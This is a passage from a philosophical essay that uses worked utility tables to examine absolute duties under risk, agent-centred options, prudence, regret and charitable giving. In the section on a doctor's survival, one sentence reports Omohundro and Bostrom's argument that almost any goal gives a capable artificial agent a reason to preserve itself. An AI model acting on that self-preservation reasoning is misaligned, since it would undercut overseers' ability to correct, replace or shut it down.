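For example, if saving one life has a utility of 10 and each further life adds 90 percent as much as the one before, the total approaches 100 but never reaches it.

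| Lives saved | Utility | Risk of killing one innocent person that this justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Up to 1% |
| 10 | 65 | Up to 6.5% |
| 20 | 88 | Up to 8.8% |
| Any number | Below 100 | Always below 10% |

This improves on a fixed threshold, which allows a 9 percent risk for a trivial benefit as readily as for saving twenty lives. The limit on risk now rises with the benefit, and a stricter duty can have a larger penalty. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, so the complaint about arbitrariness remains. Since expected utility satisfies continuity, a very small change in a probability never turns a much better act into a worse one.

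However, this view has an odd implication in the case of the skiers. Shooting one of them has a utility of 65 for the ten lives and an expected penalty of 0.06 × 1,000 = 60, so it is worth doing. Shooting both has a utility of 88 and an expected penalty of 120, so you should shoot only one and let the other kill ten people. The view is at least consistent, because the number of bullets makes no difference. But the second group of ten adds only 23 to the total because you have already saved the first group, and it is hard to see why that should make their lives matter less. If we avoid this by starting the count again with each shot, both shots are permitted when you fire them separately and forbidden when you use one bullet, which is Jackson and Smith's problem again.

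The ceiling also makes the agent extremely cautious once a lot of good is assured. With these numbers, saving fifty people for certain has a utility of 99.5, and a 99 percent chance of saving everybody on Earth has an expected utility of just under 99, so she should save the fifty. Lazar and Lee-Stronach have shown that a single real-valued function can rule out every certain violation of a duty and still permit people to drive to the airport. But the function then has to assign values to large numbers of lives in ways that many absolutists would find as hard to accept as the violations.

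Some deontologists reject expected utility for a different reason. Suppose a man recklessly endangers a woman who, by luck, is unharmed. These deontologists may say he still wronged her, by violating her rights or treating her as a mere means. If so, the moral value of an outcome depends on how likely the other outcomes were, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. We could follow Dreier's recipe and write "unharmed, after a reckless risk" into the outcome, and the theory could then represent the wrong. But escaping harm by luck would then be a different outcome from never being at risk, so we couldn't work out the value of a risky act from the values we give to safe ones.

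## Acts that are permitted but not best

Even people who believe in absolute duties think that many choices fall outside those duties. You are allowed to go to the cinema when you could be visiting somebody in hospital, and if you give a kidney to a stranger, people praise you for doing more than you had to. Philosophers call good deeds that go beyond duty "supererogatory", and they call the freedom to do less than the best an "option". An agent-favouring option lets you put your own interests ahead of other people's greater interests, and an agent-sacrificing option lets you give up your own greater interests for other people's smaller ones.

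Acts that are permitted but not best do not fit easily into a theory on which you must do whatever ranks highest in a combined utility function. Such a theory allows exactly one act unless two or more tie for first place, and a slight improvement to one of them would break the tie. Suppose you may spend Saturday either gardening or working at a food bank because both have the same utility. If the food bank could then serve one more meal, you would no longer be permitted to garden, but one meal does not seem enough to make gardening wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory, when used as a theory of what is permitted, seems to leave no interesting room for supererogation, or doing more than duty requires.

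### The painkiller and the aspirin

Suppose you are in moderate pain and own two tablets of a strong painkiller. You need both because you have built up a tolerance. Two strangers are in equal pain, and one tablet would be enough for each. In this case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that you may take the tablets or give them away. Let relief be worth 10 to each person.

| Act | Your welfare | Others' welfare | Total | Total with yours counted ten times |
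|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Give them away | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Utilitarianism ranks acts by their total benefit, so you must give the tablets away. It has the opposite fault when a sacrifice would lower the total. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. If the aspirin is worth 10 to you and 2 to the stranger, utilitarianism doesn't permit you to give it away.

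*Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (Sider 1993) tries to fix the second fault. Sider imagines that Gallant would enjoy a film but stays at home, which may be foolish but isn't immoral. If Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use, and tears it up out of spite, Gallant loses the same pleasure, but Goofus has done wrong. Sider thinks the difference is that people are permitted, but not required, to ignore their own welfare. Leaving the agent's welfare out of the calculation altogether would also explain the difference, but it would require people to undergo great pain to spare somebody else a minor inconvenience.

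Sider's theory, self/other utilitarianism, therefore ranks acts twice, once by total welfare and once by the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin produces more total welfare and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either. With the painkiller, giving the tablets away ranks higher on both, so the theory still requires it.

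Schefflerian utilitarianism, named after the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, replaces the total with one that counts the agent's welfare ten times. Taking the tablets now scores 100 to 20 on that ranking and 0 to 20 on the other, so both acts are permitted. Both are also permitted in the aspirin case, where the scores are 100 to 2 and 0 to 2.

We can compare the three theories by scoring each act as *k* times your own welfare plus everyone else's. When there are only two acts, each theory permits any act that a person could choose with a *k* in a certain range. Utilitarianism allows only *k* = 1, Sider's theory allows anything from 0 to 1, and Schefflerian utilitarianism allows anything from 0 to 10. Taking the painkiller scores 10*k* and the alternative scores 20, so choosing the painkiller requires a *k* of at least 2, which only Schefflerian utilitarianism allows. A dual ranking in effect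 limits which combined functions a decent person could have.

A single utility function can't represent which acts are permitted, because permissions, unlike utilities, aren't transitive. Frances Kamm pointed out that you may play golf rather than take a great risk to save a drowning child, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not skip the appointment to play golf.

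### Why ten?

The multiplier of ten looks arbitrary. You could keep the tablets if they would do strangers 99 units of good, but you would have to hand them over at 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the second ranking seems ad hoc, since its only purpose is to avoid unwelcome verdicts.

The theory also permits too much. Suppose the strangers own the tablets and you could steal them. You would gain 10 and they would lose 20. Theft scores 100 − 20 = 80 on the adjusted total and leaving the tablets alone scores 0, so the theory permits theft. Shelly Kagan raised a similar objection to several defences of options, which he thought might permit people to harm others as well as to refuse them help.

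Defenders of options have tried to explain why we have them, and why morality doesn't require something as good as giving a kidney. According to Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, the usual explanation is that morality gives people special permission to look after their own interests. Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, argues that if we always had to do what was best overall, we would be "mere sites for the realisation of value", and our interests would matter but we would not. Lazar (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, adds that you own your interests and so have a say in how they are used. This partly answers the charge that options are ad hoc. It may also help with the theft case, because owning your interests doesn't give you a claim on somebody else's tablets. It doesn't explain why the limit should be ten rather than five, though perhaps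 the limit is vague and no exact number is correct.

Splawn (2001) argued in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism* that even Sider's simpler theory fails, and that no recognizably act-utilitarian theory could succeed. Ashford (2001) replied in *A Response to Splawn* that Sider's theory does require people to maximize everyone's welfare except their own, but agreed that it misses some common intuitions.

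### Portmore's two rankings

Douglas Portmore avoids choosing a multiplier by ranking outcomes according to the agent's reasons. In *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* (2003), he held that you have an option when the outcome that protects your interests is morally worse but better from your position, all things considered. In his later theory, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has an outcome that you have both more moral reason and more reason overall to want.

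One of these rankings is by moral value, *m*, and the other could be a combined function, U = s + w·m. For the painkiller, let *s* be your own relief and *m* the strangers' relief. Taking the tablets then has a utility of 10, and giving them away has a utility of 20*w*. If *w* is 0.5 or less, you may take them. If *w* is greater than 0.5, giving them away ranks higher on both rankings, and you must do so. So Portmore keeps the combined function but no longer uses it alone to decide what is permitted.

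Portmore has to use the weight that morality and self-interest really have as reasons, not the weight the agent happens to feel they have. Otherwise a finder greedy enough to prefer keeping the wallet would be permitted to keep it because of his greed. So Portmore needs an answer to Sidgwick's question about how to compare morality and self-interest.

*Accommodating Options* raises a different problem, about the moral ranking. Lazar imagines that manna falls from heaven, which would give you 100 units of happiness or somebody else 10. Nobody has a prior claim to it. Portmore holds that an agent's self-interest is not in itself a moral reason for that agent, so leaving the manna for the other person is morally better and taking it is permissible selfishness. But surely it is morally best for the manna to go to the person who would benefit most. If we therefore count your 100 in the moral ranking,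 taking the manna comes first in both rankings and you are forbidden to be generous. Lazar finds the same dilemma in self-defence. It is morally better that a woman survives than that her murderous attacker does, so in killing him she does more than put herself first, yet she may also let herself be killed.

Sider's version handles the manna case better. He uses his two rankings only to determine what is permitted, and doesn't claim that together they show which act is better. So he can say that taking the manna is better overall, since it has the higher total, and that you may leave it because that is better for others.

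### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

Another approach assigns two strengths to each reason. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make not doing something wrong. Its justifying strength is its power to make an act permissible when other reasons count against it. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, credits this distinction to the philosopher Joshua Gert, who introduced it in work on rationality. Your own pain might have much justifying strength and no requiring strength. In the painkiller case, the strangers' relief has a requiring strength of 20, while your relief has a justifying strength of 100 and a requiring strength of 0. You may take the tablets because 100 exceeds 20, and you may give them away because nothing requires you to keep them.

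Lazar has a set of examples that a single strength can't explain.

- A runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and you can save them only by turning it towards two others. You may turn it.
- One trolley is heading towards the ten and another towards your son. You can stop only one of them, without hurting anyone. You may save your son.
- A trolley is heading towards your son, and you can save him only by turning it towards two people. You may not turn it.

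Let saving the ten be worth *a*, saving your son be worth *b*, and killing two people carry a penalty of *c*. If you may do only what has the highest utility, you may kill two people to save the ten only if *a* is at least *c*, and you may save your son instead of the ten only if *b* is at least *a*. Together these make *b* at least *c*, but *b* must be less than *c* if you may not kill two people to save your son. The contradiction disappears if each reason has two strengths, one for justifying acts and one for requiring them. Saving ten people can then justify killing two without requiring you to let your son die, while the duty not to kill two people can require you to let him die.

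### Options under risk

Lazar extends options to risky choices by changing the decision rule. You calculate each act's expected moral value, including the value of your own interests. You may do an act if every act with a higher expected value either would require too great a sacrifice from you for the extra good it does, or is better only because it is better for you. An act with the highest expected value is always permitted.

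For example, a man is drowning, and diving in to help him has a 1 percent chance of killing you. If each life is worth 1,000, your expected loss is 10. Suppose you must accept a loss if accepting it does others at least ten times as much good.

| Chance that diving in saves him | Expected benefit to him | Expected value of diving in, minus your risk | What you may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 490 | Only dive in |
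| 5% | 50 | 40 | Either |
| 0.5% | 5 | −5 | Either |

In the second row, diving in is better, but you aren't required to do it because the sacrifice would be too great. In the third row, staying on the bank is better, but only because it is safer for you, so you may still try to save him.

Maximizing expected utility can't reproduce this table, whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes. It would permit either act at 5 percent and at 0.5 percent only if diving in and staying had equal expected utility at both chances. But the expected utility of diving in changes at a constant rate as his chance of rescue rises, while the expected utility of staying doesn't change. If the two were equal at two chances, they would be equal at every chance, including 50 percent, where you must dive in. This supports Lazar's claim in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) that we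 must change the rule as well as the values.

The rule still needs a standard for which sacrifices are reasonable, and the figure of ten is no less arbitrary here. It also doesn't cover options that don't affect the agent's interests. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, argue that when a wrongful act becomes permissible as the lesser evil, it is often permitted but not required. For example, you might be free either to turn a trolley from five people towards one or to leave it alone, though neither choice requires any sacrifice from you. To allow for this, Lazar suggests a more general rule, which discounts the requiring reasons against an act by their probabilities and compares them with all the reasons that justify or require it.

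### All or nothing

You could also give one painkiller tablet to a stranger and keep the other, though one tablet alone does nothing for you. This helps others by 10 instead of 20, and you get nothing either way, so giving both away beats it on every ranking we have used. You may therefore help nobody or help two people, but you may not help only one.

Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in 1982, and Joe Horton has given a starker one. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, lose both your arms to save one of them, or lose both your arms to save both. If losing your arms costs you 500 and each child's life is worth 1,000, Schefflerian utilitarianism gives these scores:

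| Act | Others' welfare | Total with yours counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save one child | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| Save both | 2,000 | −3,000 |

Suppose you can save one child or two, and you would lose your arms either way. You may save neither, because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one is wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Each verdict seems plausible, but Horton noticed that together they lead to a problem. Suppose a man is willing to give his arms to save one child but won't save both because he dislikes the other. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, it seems that we ought to do the permissible one. This implies that he ought to let both children die, but a good moral theory should not discourage him from saving a child.

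Horton answers that the man's willingness to lose his arms changes what he may do. If he is prepared to lose them, he can't use their loss as an excuse, so he ought to save both children, and if he won't save both, he ought to save one. This makes sense in terms of the multiplier, because a person who chooses by a single *k* would give up his arms for one child only if *k* were below 2, and anyone with a *k* below 4 would give them up for two.

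Theron Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) describes two difficulties for this answer. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so by Horton's reasoning they were required to, and no such sacrifice is ever supererogatory. Second, if two people refuse to give up their arms and only one of them was ever willing to, only that person has done wrong, so selfish people are required to do less.

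Pummer rejects the principle that makes the two verdicts lead to trouble. Suppose one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also a further child's foot. Pressing either will drop you into red-hot coals. You may refuse to press anything, and it would be wrong to press the first button when the second is no worse for you. But it is absurd to conclude that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer's view is that you ought to save everybody or nobody, but if you are not going to save everybody, you may do the next best thing or nothing. For example, you ought to save all of three children or none, but if you won't save all three, you ought to save two or none.

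This seems a better answer than Horton's, because it keeps both of the original verdicts and doesn't imply that the man should let a child die. Some people would instead deny that saving one child is wrong. Saving one would have been heroic if no other rescue had been possible, and they may doubt that adding another option can make it wrong. Lazar objects that Portmore's rule excludes this view without argument, since the rule always compares an act with its alternatives.

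If saving only one child is wrong when you could save both, then permissions violate a condition called expansion consistency. It implies that if two acts are both permitted, adding a third option leaves both permitted or makes both wrong. Maximizing utility always satisfies this condition, because if two acts tie for the highest utility, a new act has higher utility than both or neither. But doing nothing and saving one child are both permitted when they are the only options, and when saving both is added, saving one becomes wrong while doing nothing remains permitted. We could add "and let the other die for no reason" to the description of the outcome of saving one, but the utilities would then depend on what else was possible, as they did for Sen's cake-eater.

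### Good enough, or not fully ranked

Satisficing theories keep one ranking and permit any act that is good enough. If 10 is good enough in the painkiller case, you may take the tablets or give them away. You may also give one to a stranger and flush the other down the sink, which again scores 10. In 2010 Jason Rogers proposed a version that avoids such waste. Under it, you must not make things worse than they were, and you must choose a better alternative unless doing so would require a significant sacrifice from you or the alternative is hardly any better.

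Lazar thinks Rogers's rule is too strict about harm to oneself. Under the rule, if you carelessly tear a muscle at the gym, you have acted immorally because you made things worse. You also have a moral duty to take a solitary holiday in Fiji instead of Belgium if you would enjoy it appreciably more. When nothing you can do is good enough, the rule requires you to maximize, so you might have to die to save somebody whose life would go very slightly better than yours. The theory also doesn't explain where the threshold comes from.

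Incomplete preferences are a more promising repair. If the weight *w* is a range, you may choose any act that no alternative beats at every weight in the range. A small improvement to one act needn't make it the only permitted choice, which is the result we wanted for the food bank. With two acts, this rule permits the same acts as a dual ranking that uses the two ends of the range.

An option doesn't have to involve a gap in your preferences, because you might have no doubt that you would rather keep your kidney and still be free to give it away. Lazar also argues that incomparable reasons would paralyse us. If the beauty of a national park is incomparable with an innocent person's life, he says, it is also incomparable with any small risk to that life, and such risks are everywhere. This is a good argument against reasons that can't be compared at all, but it doesn't apply to a range of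 weights. Suppose the finder's weight could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Returning the wallet is then worth between 200 and 800, against 400 for keeping it, so the two are not ranked. If the wallet has only a one in four chance of reaching its owner, returning it is worth between 50 and 200, and keeping it is better at every weight.

### Choosing without permission

A defender of the single function can say that these repairs are unnecessary, because the function was only meant to represent what a person chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory is usually a theory of rational preference, and that using it to say what is permitted is a further step. If you take the tablets and your neighbour would give hers away, your functions have different weights, and each of you does what you most prefer. Whether either of you has done wrong is a separate question.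 Your neighbour's generosity can still be supererogatory, even though giving the tablets away is what she most prefers.

This is a fair defence of the function as a theory of choice, which doesn't have to include a theory of permission. But it means giving up the claim that one rule of choice settles both what is right and what is advantageous. It also leaves out people who care about permission when they choose. Many people would happily take the tablets if that were allowed, but would give them away if taking them were wrong. To represent such a person, we have to subtract a penalty from her utility for wrong acts, so we first need to know which acts are wrong. A dual ranking could identify them, and her combined function could then apply the penalty.

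## Self-interest as a means to moral goals, and the reverse

In the theories discussed so far, the agent's own good counts in itself, either as a term in the utility function or as the basis of an option. But a person could care about nothing except moral goals and still look after herself, because she can't do much good if she is dead, ill or bankrupt. Philosophers would call her moral goals final, because she values them for themselves, and her own good instrumental, because she values it only for what it brings about.

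### What the agent's survival is worth

Imagine a doctor in a remote district whose only final goal is other people's welfare. For her, staying alive has this value:

value of survival = expected moral value if she lives − expected moral value if she dies

Suppose the doctor will do 5,000 units of good in the rest of her career. If she dies, the district will have no doctor for years, and the nurses will do only 1,000. Her survival is then worth 4,000 units, so she should wear a seat belt. The expected value of her survival also depends on how she might change. If there is some chance that she will lose interest in her patients and start selling them useless supplements, the figure of 5,000 is too high.

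Her health, savings and reputation get their value in the same way. Suppose she sees 40 patients a week for 50 weeks, or 2,000 a year. If four more weeks of holiday would leave her fresh enough to see 45 a week in the other 46, she would see 2,070, so she should take the holiday for her patients' sake.

This looks like ordinary prudence from the outside. The difference shows when she is compared with a colleague who has the same moral goal but also a self-interest term with weight *w* = 1. Moral value here means other people's welfare.

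| What is at stake | Moral value | Benefit to the doctor | Total for the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving when nobody can replace her | 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 | 200 | 4,200 |
| Surviving when an equally good successor is ready | 5,000 − 5,000 = 0 | 200 | 200 |
| A long retirement on a pension that could have funded the clinic | 0 − 50 = −50 | 100 | 50 |
| Pain relief in her last week of life | 0 | 5 | 5 |
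| Surviving when her life insurance would pay for slightly better care | 5,000 − 5,010 = −10 | 200 | 190 |

The purely moral doctor considers only the moral value. In the first row, both doctors will go to great lengths to stay alive, so we would learn little about their motives by watching them. They differ in the other rows. The purely moral doctor doesn't mind dying once a successor is ready. She turns down the retirement, is indifferent to the pain relief, and would give up her life for a net gain of 10. Her colleague would do that only if *w* were above 20.

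The two figures in each row differ only by the benefit to the doctor. This benefit is a small part of the total when she is hard to replace, and most or all of it when she isn't. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued similarly that almost any final goal gives a capable artificial agent a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for the goal by continuing to exist. But this reason disappears if something else, such as a successor with the same goal, would serve the goal equally well.

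It seems wrong that the dying doctor has no reason to want morphine when she would give it to any patient in the same state. A utilitarian would say that her goal leaves out her own welfare. If she counts it as she counts everyone else's, the pain relief is worth 5 to her as well, and with *w* at 1 she makes the same choice as her colleague in every row. All her final goals are still moral, but they now include concern for herself as one person among many, so her self-interest is no longer just a means.

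### Duties to look after oneself

Kant thought we have an indirect duty to secure our own happiness, because people who are poor, ill or miserable face strong temptations to neglect their duties. The duty's aim is the person's moral character, and happiness is only a means of removing obstacles to it. So the duty applies only as far as there are temptations to remove. The dying doctor would have a duty to take the morphine if the pain might make her cruel to the nurses, but not if she could bear it patiently.

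Sidgwick found in common-sense morality a duty to seek our own happiness, except where we can promote other people's welfare by sacrificing it. He called this the Duty of Prudence, and remarked that when people praise prudence as a virtue, they often mean only the skill of calculating well. It is more obvious that people pursue their own happiness badly than that they want it too little.

He also held that people have a strict duty to preserve their own lives, even when those lives will contain more pain than pleasure. A person may go to certain death to do a strict duty, to save somebody else or for a "very important gain to society", but not merely to escape pain. A net gain of 10 from an insurance policy would hardly count as a very important gain. On this view, the doctor's survival has moral value apart from her usefulness and her happiness, so the table would need another term.

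### When a means becomes an end

A doctor who rests, marries and makes friends only because these things make her a better doctor seems to be missing something. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton described Juan, whose wife Linda lives in another city. She is feeling low, so he makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare might do more good if he gave it to Oxfam. Railton thinks even a consequentialist can approve of Juan's character, because people who love somebody enough to make such trips may do more good over their lives than people who calculate every time. Juan doesn't have to think about the general good when he buys the ticket, as long as he would change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

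But does Juan then love Linda for herself, or as a means to a better world? Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, answers a similar question about self-interest. Suppose you are in prison for life with two cellmates you don't care about. You would enjoy life more if you did care about them, so you ask the prison psychologists to make you fond of them, and they succeed. Twenty years later you get a chance to escape, but only by doing something that would greatly harm them. Your concern for them still holds you back, though it now conflicts with the motive that led you to acquire it. A desire for a painful operation is different, because it vanishes as soon as you learn that the operation won't improve your health. Hooker concludes that we can acquire a desire as a means to something else and then want its object for its own sake.

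The same should be true in the other direction. If the purely moral doctor learns to love her husband and her own life because this makes her a better doctor, she ends up with final goals that aren't moral. Her original function gave her a reason to replace it with a combined function, though she might still regret the change from her old point of view when it happens.

### Arvan on regret

Perhaps the finder of the wallet should be honest for his own sake. Arvan (2020), in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality*, argues that prudent people learn to treat wrongdoing as a risk that is never worth taking, because they might regret it terribly, and to believe that moral conduct always works out better for them over a lifetime. They pursue their interests within these standing constraints, so they don't calculate whether each theft would benefit them.

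Arvan's argument starts from how little we know about our own futures. A person may become a narcissist after choosing fame over love, or may repent of a selfish life, as St Augustine did. Another example is Bricker's old man, who looks back with disgust on the success he had aimed at. In a blog post about his book *Neurofunctional Prudence & Morality*, Arvan adopts a proposal by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who asks what you would choose if you didn't know how your life would turn out. The proposed rule is minimax regret, which means choosing the act whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

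Suppose the finder would regret losing the 400 if he stayed selfish, and would give 2,000 to undo the theft if he developed a conscience.

| Act | Regret if he stays selfish | Regret if he develops a conscience | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Return the wallet | 400 | 0 | 400 |

By this rule he should return the wallet, even though nobody saw him. But the rule ignores probabilities. If he has only a 1 percent chance of developing a conscience, his expected regret is 20 for keeping the wallet and 396 for returning it. The rule's answer also depends on the amount of money. If the wallet were worth 5,000 to him, the greatest possible regret would come from returning it, so he should keep it. Arvan holds that minimax regret comes closer to maximizing expected lifetime utility the more somebody cares about their past and future. The table doesn't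 refute this, but the finder would have to care a great deal about his past and future for the rule to come close in his case.

Arvan also uses the uncertainty to derive the content of morality. He argues that if you want to avoid regret, you should act on interests that all your possible future selves could agree to share. Some of those selves are selfish, and others care about strangers or animals, so an agreement among them has to be fair to everyone you could end up caring about. Richard Dees objected that this works only if moral acts have greater expected value for the agent than immoral ones. Arvan replies that he has no proof of this and claims only that prudent people typically have attitudes that make it true for them.

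He supports this by pointing out that criminals often go to prison, dictators lose power, and unfaithful spouses end up divorced. But nearly all of these people suffered because somebody found out, so we can't learn much about the finder from their cases. The wrongdoers we know about are also a poor guide to how the others fared. Arvan also cites more relevant research, which suggests that moral behaviour improves people's health and well-being.

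Arvan acknowledges that some dictators may never suffer for their crimes, and that some people may jump queues and never return favours without any ill effects. He says the number of such people is an empirical question, and he takes seriously the possibility that morality does not bind them. So if the finder has already absorbed the attitudes Arvan describes, he will return the wallet, and doing so will be in his interest because he would hate himself for keeping it. Arvan has no argument that a finder without those attitudes must return it.

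### Hooker's case against

Hooker accepts that it can be in our interest to care about other things more than our own interest. He imagines Catherine, a new university student from a remote farm who loves going to lectures on every subject. She goes to so many that she sometimes makes herself ill, and on those days she would be better off staying in bed. But if her curiosity were weak enough to give way on those days, she would be bored. Most of us can't switch off a strong desire whenever it is inconvenient.

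Perhaps honesty and kindness are like Catherine's curiosity. Hooker partly agrees about kindness, because nearly everyone needs affection, people rarely give it to someone who doesn't care about them, and it is very hard to fake concern for years. But this gives you a reason to care only about the people whose affection you need. Some terrible villains are devoted to their families. The owner of the wallet is a stranger, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

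Hooker tests whether an honest life is good for you in itself, as friendship is, by comparing two people. One had deep and lasting friendships but achieved nothing. The other spent his whole adult life righting a great wrong, and had no friends, comfort or pleasure. We feel less sorry for the first because of his friendships. Hooker thinks the second man's morality doesn't make us feel any less sorry for him, although we may admire him more.

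That leaves rewards and punishments. Hooker points out that people punish what their society thinks is wrong, which may not actually be wrong, and that they can punish only what they discover. Even a robber who is caught might serve a few years in prison and then enjoy the stolen millions abroad. If a bank clerk has good statistics showing that embezzlers rarely get caught, the expected gain from embezzling may exceed the expected loss.

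Not everybody has such statistics, and some philosophers think that a person who doesn't know the odds should avoid the worst possible outcome. Hooker replies that such caution makes sense with money, because each extra pound usually matters less than the one before, but a measure of personal benefit already reflects this. We also usually know something about the odds, and he suggests giving less weight to less reliable information. Suppose one tipster, who is 30 percent reliable, gives a horse an 80 percent chance, and another, who is 90 percent reliable, gives a second horse a 60 percent chance. Hooker multiplies the figures and prefers the second horse by 54 to 24. This method is crude, as he half admits by calling it a guess, because a tipster's unreliability doesn't reduce a horse's chance of winning. But he is still right that being unsure of the odds doesn't make every crime a bad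 bet. The finder in an empty street, for example, has good evidence that nobody is watching.

Hooker's strongest concession is that people reason badly about temptation. They exaggerate benefits that come soon and underestimate the chance of discovery, so they should distrust any calculation that favours theft. This gives real people a reason to have a fairly firm habit of honesty, since a real finder can never be as sure that nobody saw him as the one in the example is. But if honesty is useful only for this reason, his best habit would probably be one that sometimes gave way, unlike a thoroughly moral person's. David Gauthier's argument that honest dispositions benefit the people who have them because others can detect them doesn't help here either, since the owner will never meet the finder.

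Hooker argues that moral requirements give us reasons whatever we happen to want, so the finder still has a reason to return the wallet. But he reluctantly denies that moral reasons are always the strongest.

### The hypnotist

In *A Justification of Moral Values*, the philosopher Zuboff describes an even more unpleasant choice. A man called Gyges will receive £10 if he presses a button that kills a distant stranger, and the death will look like an accident. When Zuboff put the case to applicants in university interviews, most believed Gyges had a reason not to press the button, but eventually gave up trying to find it. Many appealed to his conscience. Zuboff then added a hypnotist who could remove any regret by making Gyges forget what he had done, or even believe that he had saved somebody's life.

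If the finder returns the wallet only to avoid regret, he should keep it and visit the hypnotist, provided the fee is less than 400. Arvan could answer that no such hypnotist exists, and that his theory is about real life. That answer is reasonable if we want to know whether honesty is usually in a person's interest. But many people would refuse the hypnotist's offer, and fear of regret can't explain why.

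Zuboff gives the example of his brother, who lives across the Atlantic and whom he wants to do well. Suppose Zuboff must choose between his brother doing well while Zuboff believes he is doing badly, and his brother doing badly while Zuboff believes he is doing well. Zuboff will forget having chosen. He would choose the first, though it will make him miserable, because he cares about how his brother is doing and not just about his own feelings. In a combined utility function, his brother's life belongs to the moral term and Zuboff's peace of mind to the self-interest term. Someone with only the self-interest term would choose to believe falsely that his brother was doing well.

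### Good feelings and good results

In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky advises getting good feelings and good results from different sources. If the two are different things, we may be able to get each more efficiently this way. LessWrong's *Fuzzies* defines a "fuzzy" as a unit of the warm feeling people get from believing they have done good. A "utilon" here is a unit of good actually done.

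Yudkowsky once noticed a parked car with its boot wide open, and knocked on the owner's door to tell them. He already worked for a non-profit organization and doubted that this was the most useful way to spend a minute. He called it a "selfish good deed" that restored his willpower and perhaps kept his altruism from fading. He advises a new billionaire to pursue warm feelings, status and expected good separately. For warm feelings, the billionaire could give $10,000 in person to a struggling student who is about to drop out. For status, they could give $100,000 to a fashionable prize and boast about it. They should then choose the charity that does the most expected good per dollar, ignoring feelings and status, and give it at least twenty times what they gave the student. A single cheque for $10 million to a breast-cancer charity would be admirable, but would probably produce less warm feeling,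 less status and less good.

A person with one additive utility function can have good reason to follow the advice, so it doesn't require the two separate functions that Goetz rejected in *Morality is not about willpower*. Suppose a woman has £1,050 to give away, and her utility is her good feeling plus the good she does, with a weight of 1. She can spend the money £50 at a time, in three ways.

- A gift to a neighbour gives her a good feeling worth 60 the first time, 30 the second, and half as much again each time after that. (We can ignore the little good it does.)
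- An efficient charity does 40 units of good with every £50, but she feels nothing.
- A well-known charity does 20 units of good with every £50, and gives her a feeling worth 15 the first time, which halves each time.

The first gift to a neighbour is worth 60, more than the efficient charity's 40, but the second is worth only 30. A gift to the well-known charity is never worth more than 20 + 15 = 35. So she should give £50 to a neighbour and £1,000 to the efficient charity, which happens to be Yudkowsky's ratio of twenty to one.

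| How she spends the £1,050 | Good feeling | Good done | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 to a neighbour, £1,000 to the efficient charity | 60 | 800 | 860 |
| All to the efficient charity | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| All to the well-known charity | About 30 | 420 | About 450 |
| All to neighbours | About 120 | 0 | About 120 |

She uses one function to decide how much to spend on each of the two, and she buys them separately because of what each pound buys. If the well-known charity did 30 units of good with every £50, her first £50 there would score 45, and she would include that gift. Buying the two separately is therefore not a rule for everyone, and it works less well for people who get a warm feeling only from gifts they believe are efficient.

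Goetz and Yudkowsky also differ on the warm feelings, which Goetz counts as part of altruism and Yudkowsky counts as a benefit to himself. Zuboff's hypnotist can help to distinguish wanting the feeling from wanting to help. If you would be just as happy with a false memory of helping Goetz's old lady across the street, you wanted the feeling. If you would insist on really having helped her, your utility function needs a term for that, but it can still be a single function.

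A purely moral donor might buy the same things. Yudkowsky describes the spending on warm feelings as a 5 percent overhead for staying altruistic, though he admits he has never tested whether he needs it. Suppose that giving £50 to a neighbour instead of the efficient charity does 40 fewer units of good this year, but makes the donor 10 percentage points less likely to give up on charity next year, when she would do 800 units of good. The expected gain next year is 80 units, which exceeds the loss of 40, so she should give the £50 to her neighbour even if her own feelings count for nothing. In the last year she plans to give, there is no later giving to protect, so she should send the whole £1,050 to the efficient charity, whereas the woman with the combined function would still give £50 to her neighbour.

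## Promises and cooperation: changing the payoffs or changing the decision rule

When somebody finds a wallet in an empty street, nobody else has a decision to make. A promise is different, because another person relies on it, and what they do depends on what they expect from you. Game theorists study this kind of problem mostly through the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two prisoners who can each inform on the other. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows the other's choice. They then receive these amounts of money, with yours first:

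| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If you care only about your own money, you do better by defecting. You get 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defecting is called dominant because it is better whatever the other player does. If the other player reasons the same way, you each end up with 1 when you could each have had 3.

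### What the payoffs include

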